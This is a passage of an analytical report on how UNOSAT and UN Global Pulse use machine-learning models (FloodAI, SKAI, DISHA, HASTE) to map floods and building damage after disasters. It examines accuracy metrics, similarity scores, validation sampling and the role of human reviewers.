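The best reason to check a model's flood maps is that the model can fail badly in an unfamiliar landscape without any sign of it in the output. Even a mature service like Copernicus has weaknesses. The University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a novel non-flooded time-series approach* explains that an algorithm Copernicus uses compares each image with an estimate of the same ground when dry. The estimate ignores recent changes in conditions, so the algorithm can exaggerate the flooded area.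 An analyst who knows the region may notice this quickly. Checking only a random sample of maps would show how often the model fails, but a bad map could still reach an aid agency.

If radar does not show the water in a street, an analyst who checks the flood map against the same radar image may miss it too. Finding that water takes another kind of image or a report from someone who is there.

The case for retraining is weaker for floods than for shelters. In shelter mapping, correcting a few tiles improves the rest of the same map. In the flood procedure that UNITAR described in 2021, the analyst corrects the whole map and sends it out, and the model is then fine-tuned on those corrections for future floods. Retraining should help most where floods return every year, and UNITAR mentions saving versions of the model for such regions. But neither Nemni and colleagues nor Logar and colleagues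 measured how much retraining improves a flood map.

Nemni and colleagues noted that analysts can delete false water more easily than they can add water the model has missed. They concluded that higher precision might be preferable, even if it lowers recall. But the ease of deleting false water seems to favor a model that marks too much water over one that marks too little. Higher precision makes more sense when nobody will correct the map.

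On balance, UNOSAT should keep checking maps that agencies will use to plan a response. The hour this adds is short compared with the days between satellite passes. For continuous monitoring of large areas, unchecked maps with a clear warning are probably better than no maps.

### FloodAI in use

UNOSAT first used the model in an emergency in July 2020, after monsoon rains flooded much of Bangladesh. It ran the automated and semi-automated methods side by side (UNITAR, 2020) and used the model again in Myanmar later that month. UNOSAT's director, Einar Bjørgo, called the "fully automated processing method" a game changer, though the same announcement described the process as "almost fully automated".

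The system, now called FloodAI, had a larger trial in January 2021, when Tropical Cyclone Eloise struck central Mozambique. UNITAR reported that UNOSAT produced automatic maps of the Sofala region from images taken on 25, 26 and 31 January, and another that combined two weeks of flooding. According to UNITAR, analysts checked the output and found that it needed no manual corrections. This is encouraging, but four of the 15 training images came from Mozambique, more than from any other country.

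UNOSAT then moved from single maps towards continuous monitoring. UN Nepal's *UNOSAT FloodAI Dashboards for Nepal* (2021) announced web pages where officials could follow floods as they developed. According to slides in NVIDIA's training course *Disaster Risk Monitoring Using Satellite Imagery*, the system automatically downloaded new Sentinel-1 images, ran the model on processors at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and sent maps and statistics to the dashboard. When Bangladesh flooded again in June 2024, the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Flood in Bangladesh* (2024) listed a FloodAI dashboard among its resources.

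UNOSAT was still using machine learning to map floods in 2026. It published *Satellite detected water extents as of 31 December 2025 in Sofala Province* (2026) two days after the satellite image was taken, and attributes the map to "an automated machine-learning-based analysis", most likely FloodAI or a successor. The map shows about 320 square kilometres of flooding in an area of 32,000, with an estimated 2,300 people in or near the water.

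UNOSAT sometimes maps floods without radar. Its *Satellite detected water extents from 26 August to 7 September 2025* (2025), which maps severe floods in Pakistan, uses images from VIIRS, a satellite sensor that can't image the ground through cloud. VIIRS pixels are at least 375 metres wide, so each covers as much ground as about 1,400 Sentinel-1 pixels. But VIIRS passes over every day, which probably made it the better choice for a flood across most of a country. The map covers about 870,000 square kilometres of cloud-free land, of which 39,200 appeared flooded.

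All these maps combine the flooded area with WorldPop, a dataset that estimates how many people live in each place, which adds another source of error. UNOSAT warns on its Nepal dashboard that the method may greatly overestimate the number of people affected in cities, where radar also tends to miss water. The two errors have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

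The maps of Sofala and Pakistan both carry a notice that nobody has yet validated them in the field, so the notice is not specific to AI. It refers to checks on the ground, not to an analyst's quality control. Readers need to know about both, so each map should also state whether an analyst approved it.

Newer models will not remove the need for ground checks. Tulbure, Caineta and colleagues (2025) used a large model already trained on many kinds of satellite data, but still noted in *Leveraging AI multimodal geospatial foundation models for improved near-real-time flood mapping* that accuracy in practice depends heavily on labelled examples. Nemni and colleagues had proposed training on data gathered with field teams, which they expected to be very expensive. UNOSAT asks for feedback from the ground, and its Myanmar dashboard links to UN-ASIGN, an app for sending photographs from a disaster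 area. But UNITAR's evaluation found that UNOSAT had not followed an earlier evaluation's recommendation to adopt the app for assessing impacts in real time.

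## Finding damaged buildings after disasters

A flood map can show which buildings stood in water, but not which of them collapsed. To identify collapsed buildings, an analyst usually compares satellite images of each building from before and after the disaster. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts still make most damage maps by eye, which is slow and hard to scale when several disasters happen at once. UNOSAT also has many other requests to meet, and in 2025 it produced more than 790 maps and other products for partners in over 41 countries, according to UNITAR's *Results Report 2025*. After a large disaster, aid agencies often can't wait for a full assessment and have to choose which areas the analysts should map first.

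### DISHA and its link to PulseSatellite

Google.org, the Jain Family Institute, McKinsey and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation founded DISHA, formerly called the Global Data Access Initiative, under UN Global Pulse's leadership. Aid agencies need much the same information after any disaster, so DISHA negotiates access to data and models for all of them, and each agency doesn't need a separate agreement with a company such as Google. Besides its satellite tools, DISHA runs a system in the Philippines that uses mobile phone data to estimate poverty and detect displacement.

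Tomaz Logar, the lead author of the 2020 PulseSatellite paper, also worked on the damage system, and UN Global Pulse planned to add damage detection to PulseSatellite through DISHA. But UN Global Pulse's accounts don't describe the damage system as built on PulseSatellite, and the system runs on Google's models.

### How the first version worked

The main model is SKAI, which Google Research developed with the World Food Programme's Innovation Accelerator and the AI company InstaDeep. Bromley and colleagues described how UNOSAT used it in the first version of the system:

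1. UNOSAT obtains sharp images from before and after the disaster. This can take several days, especially if clouds cover the area.
2. Google's Open Buildings model outlines the buildings. The team can also take outlines from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain.
3. A "zero-shot" version of SKAI, which has had no examples from this disaster, produces a rough map of the damage from the later image alone. Analysts use it to decide where to look more closely.
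4. The analysts label a sample of buildings by comparing the two images.
5. The team fine-tunes another version of SKAI on these labels and runs it on the remaining buildings.
6. An analyst reviews the result and corrects it if necessary before UNOSAT releases it.

Fine-tuning is useful because damage varies so much. An earthquake may reduce a house to rubble, while a hurricane may take off the roof and leave the walls standing. Cioppa and colleagues found that models still have difficulty with disasters and regions absent from their training data.

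The sample in step 4 is stratified, which means the team draws buildings from separate groups instead of picking them all at random. If only 2% of buildings are damaged, a random sample would need about 25,000 buildings to include 500 damaged ones. Drawing more heavily from the areas that look worst on the rough map avoids most of that labeling. But the rough map then influences which buildings the analysts label. If zero-shot SKAI misses houses with flood damage but intact roofs, few of them may enter the sample, and the fine-tuned model may then miss them too.

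A missing outline is harder to recover from, because the later steps only cover buildings that have one. In a hypothetical town with 200 damaged buildings, Open Buildings outlines 170 of them, and SKAI correctly flags 136 of those. Recall is 80% for the outlined buildings (136 out of 170) but 68% for the whole town (136 out of 200). A reviewer who checks every outlined building can find the 34 that SKAI missed, but not the 30 that were never outlined. If small, flimsy houses are both harder to outline and more likely to collapse, the homes of the people who most need help are also the most likely to be missing from the map.

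### The test on nine past disasters

UNOSAT compared AI-assisted maps with fully manual ones for nine disasters between December 2021 and July 2024. The disasters included earthquakes in Syria and Morocco, floods in Rwanda and Bangladesh, a fire in Tunisia and a volcanic eruption in Tonga. On average, AI assistance let the team cover seven times as much area and cut the time for a first assessment by a factor of six, to less than a day.

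If both gains applied to the same job, the team covered 42 times as much ground per hour. But Bromley and colleagues called the quick results "directional findings", so they were probably less detailed than a finished manual map. The time saved presumably also excludes the wait for images, which can take several days.

SKAI reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more when the analysts supplied a large enough sample with a good balance of damaged and undamaged buildings. As with floods, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the test buildings were damaged, which Bromley and colleagues don't report.

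An accuracy of 0.75 could also mean many false alarms. If SKAI correctly classified 75% of damaged buildings and 75% of undamaged ones, and a hurricane damaged 1,000 of a city's 10,000 buildings, SKAI would find 750 of the damaged buildings but also flag 2,250 undamaged ones. Only a quarter of the buildings it flagged would be damaged.

The result also depends on what counts as damage. One of the sample maps from the test has a separate colour for "potentially damaged" buildings. Cioppa and colleagues argue that this kind of category describes the analyst's uncertainty, not the building's condition, so a test should not treat it like the other categories. Counting those buildings as damaged, counting them as intact or leaving them out could give the same map three different scores.

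The best models needed at least 500 examples per class, so at least 1,000 labels to separate damaged buildings from undamaged ones. Some disasters damage fewer than 500 buildings in the area an agency wants to map, which leaves too few examples of damage for the model.

Other methods may need fewer labelled examples than the 500 SKAI needs. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable tool from Microsoft that trains a new model for each disaster. In one of its two methods, a general-purpose vision model converts each building's image into a list of numbers, and a much simpler model learns from a few labels which numbers indicate damage. With a few dozen labels per disaster, the best version ranked a damaged building above an undamaged one 84% of the time. With half of the available labels, this rose to about 92%. The test used a tidy research dataset, so results in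 a real emergency may be worse.

### Hurricane Melissa and the similarity score

UNOSAT began using the DISHA system in emergencies in late 2025. UN Global Pulse reports 11 activations in nine countries, covering earthquakes, floods, cyclones and "complex emergencies". The largest example it describes is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. The system processed images of 3,776 square kilometres and gave more than 385,000 buildings a preliminary damage score.

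Afterwards, UNOSAT compared the output with manual maps. UN Global Pulse reports similarity scores (which it calls r²) of 0.84 to 0.94, including 0.91 for the parish of Saint Elizabeth, where the manual map came from UNOSAT and the EU's Copernicus emergency service. It considers scores above 0.8 good enough for operational use.

UN Global Pulse doesn't give a formula for the score, but it describes correlating two datasets, and its maps show the density of damage. The score is therefore most likely a squared correlation between the densities on the two maps. It would be high if the places with the most damage on one map also had the most on the other, in roughly the same proportions, even if the amounts were wrong.

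Suppose the manual map shows 10, 20 and 40 damaged buildings per square kilometre in three districts, and the model finds 5, 10 and 20. The model has missed half the damage in every district, but the squared correlation is 1. A second model that finds 14, 16 and 40 gets the total right but scores only 0.93. UN Global Pulse says a score of 1 means that the two maps are identical, which is not true of a squared correlation. The coefficient of determination, which is also called R², is lower when the model undercounts. If UNOSAT used it to compare the maps directly, the first model would score about −0.13, and the reported scores of 0.84 to 0.94 would be much stronger evidence.

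Density also hides mistakes about individual buildings because, as with shelter counts, false detections can offset missed ones.

Robinson and colleagues describe an outside test of an earlier Microsoft damage map, in which researchers compared the map with the actual condition of health facilities after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. The map identified only 43% of the damaged facilities, or 71% when the researchers combined its predictions over an area. Its agreement with a comparable Google model was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test did not cover the DISHA system, but its results are a good reason not to infer DISHA's accuracy for single buildings from its density scores.

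UN Global Pulse says the Melissa comparison also took into account that SKAI mainly detects severe damage and destruction. It probably did this by leaving lightly damaged buildings out of the manual maps. That is a fair test of what the model is meant to do, but lighter damage can be a large part of the total, and families with a hole in the roof also need help. UNOSAT's *Building Damage Assessment in Black River Village, Saint Elizabeth Parish* (2025) lists about 314 destroyed buildings and 1,183 damaged ones, though some of the 1,183 may have had severe damage.

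### What it means to check 385,000 buildings

An analyst who spent five seconds on each of the 385,000 buildings would need about 535 hours, or more than 13 working weeks. Review at this scale therefore has to be more limited, such as looking over the worst-hit areas or checking a sample. UN Global Pulse doesn't describe what UNOSAT's analysts did before they released the Melissa results.

Analysts could estimate the model's errors by checking a random sample of buildings. Suppose the model flags 40,000 buildings and leaves 345,000 unflagged. An analyst checks 400 random unflagged buildings, which takes less than seven hours at a minute each, and finds that eight, or 2%, are damaged. The model has then probably missed about 6,900 damaged buildings, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3,500 to 13,400. Checking another 400 from the flagged group would estimate the model's precision to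 within about five percentage points. Sampling wouldn't, however, correct the errors among the thousands of buildings outside the sample.

HASTE already includes a check of this kind. Its users label a validation sample, and the software calculates precision and recall and puts a range around the total number of damaged buildings. Robinson and colleagues published these scores for several disasters:

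| Place | Disaster | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Black River, Jamaica | Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | 82% | 96% |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica | Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | 71% | 86% |
| Saint Elizabeth, Jamaica | Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | 91% | 76% |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, February | Cyclone Gezani, 2026 | 79% | 97% |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, March | Cyclone Gezani, 2026 | 87% | 83% |
| Rolling Fork, United States | Tornado, 2023 | 86% | 80% |
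| Lahaina, United States | Wildfire, 2023 | 96% | 99% |

The Rolling Fork scores are the most trustworthy because they come from checks on the ground, while the scores for Jamaica and Madagascar measure agreement with a person's reading of the images. Those scores are still more useful than a similarity score, because an agency using the Montego Bay map knows from them that nearly three in ten flagged buildings are probably undamaged. UN Global Pulse should publish the same figures for the DISHA system, especially as the new interface already produces samples for validation.

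A map should also show which buildings clouds hid, because readers could otherwise mistake them for undamaged ones. In HASTE's Black River area, clouds hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines, and HASTE marked those buildings as unknown.

UNOSAT's descriptions of its Melissa damage maps were cautious but incomplete. UNOSAT calls its Black River Village analysis preliminary and not yet validated in the field, and asks for feedback from the ground. Its *Building Damage Assessment in White House Village, Whitehouse District, Westmoreland Parishe* (2025), which lists 1,875 affected buildings, has the same notice. Neither description mentions AI. Analysts may well have made both maps by hand, since each covers a single village, but readers can't tell. UNOSAT has since credited machine learning on its Sofala flood map, and it could do the same on its damage maps.

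### From damaged buildings to tonnes of debris

Errors in a damage map can carry over into estimates based on it. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used the Melissa maps to work out, in days instead of weeks, how much debris the storm had left and where clearance should begin. It estimated about 4.8 million tonnes of debris, including 2.1 million from buildings. UNDP called these minimum estimates, based on damage data from UNOSAT and Copernicus. Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, cited the analysis in parliament.

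An undercount that r² does not reveal would make such a total too low. If the damage data missed a fifth of the building debris, the true figure would be about 2.6 million tonnes instead of 2.1 million. UNDP's warning covers this possibility, but people planning truck routes may see only the headline number.

In *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* (2022), Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz of UN Global Pulse described how chains of AI models can go wrong. In their hypothetical example, one model maps a flood and a second uses the map to plan routes for aid workers. The aid workers arrive at the wrong place and blame the flood map, although the route model made the mistake. The mapping team then adjusts a model that was right, which makes its next map worse. Each model might have passed its own safety assessment. They proposed testing the whole chain together and assigning someone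 to oversee it.

PulseSatellite and DISHA's fine-tuning both use corrections to retrain models, but a correction doesn't always come from a model error. If an agency reports that a house flagged as damaged is intact, SKAI may have misclassified the image, but the building's outline may also have been out of place, or the owner may have since repaired the roof. Only the first is a reason to retrain SKAI.

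Differences between models can also distort comparisons of maps over time. Bromley and colleagues hoped that faster assessments would let agencies follow a crisis as it develops. In Toamasina, HASTE classified many buildings as damaged in February and undamaged in March, and Robinson and colleagues couldn't separate repairs from disagreement between the two models. If 1,000 buildings were damaged on both dates, a model with the February scores in the table would flag about 1,230 buildings and one with the March scores about 950, a 22% drop without any repairs.

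### Wider access and optional labelling

At first, only UNOSAT's expert analysts could use the DISHA system. Bromley and colleagues presented this as a safeguard, because the analysts could spot and correct its mistakes. UN Global Pulse now invites requests from other UN humanitarian teams, and in July 2026 DISHA (2026) described its tools as open to all humanitarian organisations.

Analysts without data science training can now do everything through a graphical interface. They upload the images and mark the area, Open Buildings outlines the buildings, and they receive a first damage assessment without training a model. Labelling examples and fine-tuning are optional. Google has also supplied newer models, which UN Global Pulse says improved performance significantly, so the results from the nine-disaster test may no longer apply.

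Making fine-tuning optional is reasonable if the new models work well without it. Skipping it saves time in an emergency and helps in places with too few damaged buildings to train on. But UN Global Pulse doesn't give separate scores for maps made with and without fine-tuning, so new users have little basis for deciding whether to skip it. Labelling buildings for fine-tuning also left analysts better prepared to notice the model's mistakes, because comparing hundreds of buildings by hand showed them what the damage looks like.

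The published steps for the new interface don't include approval by a trained analyst before release. Agencies may have their own checks, but UNOSAT's experience was the original reason for trusting the output. DISHA should require a named, trained reviewer for any map an agency publishes, and the map should include a note on whether anyone labelled local examples.

### Will reviewers catch the mistakes?

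A reviewer who has seen the model get many buildings right may start to accept its output without looking closely. The risk is probably greatest for missed damage, which is harder to spot than a false alarm because the map colours only the buildings the model flags and leaves hundreds of thousands unmarked. Time pressure and a high similarity score from the previous disaster both increase the risk.

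There is little evidence on how often this happens in humanitarian mapping. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz assume that people treat the data they receive as reliable unless they see otherwise, but their scenario is a thought experiment. Neither Bromley and colleagues nor UN Global Pulse reports how many of the model's errors the analysts caught. UNOSAT could measure this with little effort by adding, say, 100 known errors to a practice map and counting how many the reviewers correct. Comparing the result with a manual map of the same area would also show whether the model's suggestions had made the reviewers less careful.

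The main reply to these worries is that agencies might otherwise have no map when they need one. Qehaja (2026), in *Better crisis data, faster recovery*, makes this case for RAPIDA, UNDP's rapid assessment tool, which combines satellite images and AI with information from the ground. Governments have to decide within days which roads to clear and which hospitals to repair, and they can refine an early estimate later.

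Five days after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, UNDP (2026) used RAPIDA to estimate 1.2 million tonnes of debris in the worst-hit areas of La Guaira state. By 24 July, after drone surveys and inspections by engineers, the estimate had risen to 2.1 million tonnes. Some of the increase may reflect wider coverage rather than errors in the damage map, but the first figure was much too low for ordering trucks for the whole clean-up. Still, the early estimate gave the authorities a reason to start clearing debris weeks before the better figure was available.

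This reply is convincing for decisions about areas. If an agency is choosing which of ten towns to visit first, a map that misses a third of the damage in every town will usually still rank them correctly. The reply is much weaker for decisions about individual homes, where a missed building could leave a family without help. After Melissa, Jamaica's government sent teams to verify damage in priority communities, and Holness said it would complete its checks on beneficiaries as access improved, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). An unreviewed damage map can help agencies decide where to send such teams first, but they should not use one to reject a household's claim.
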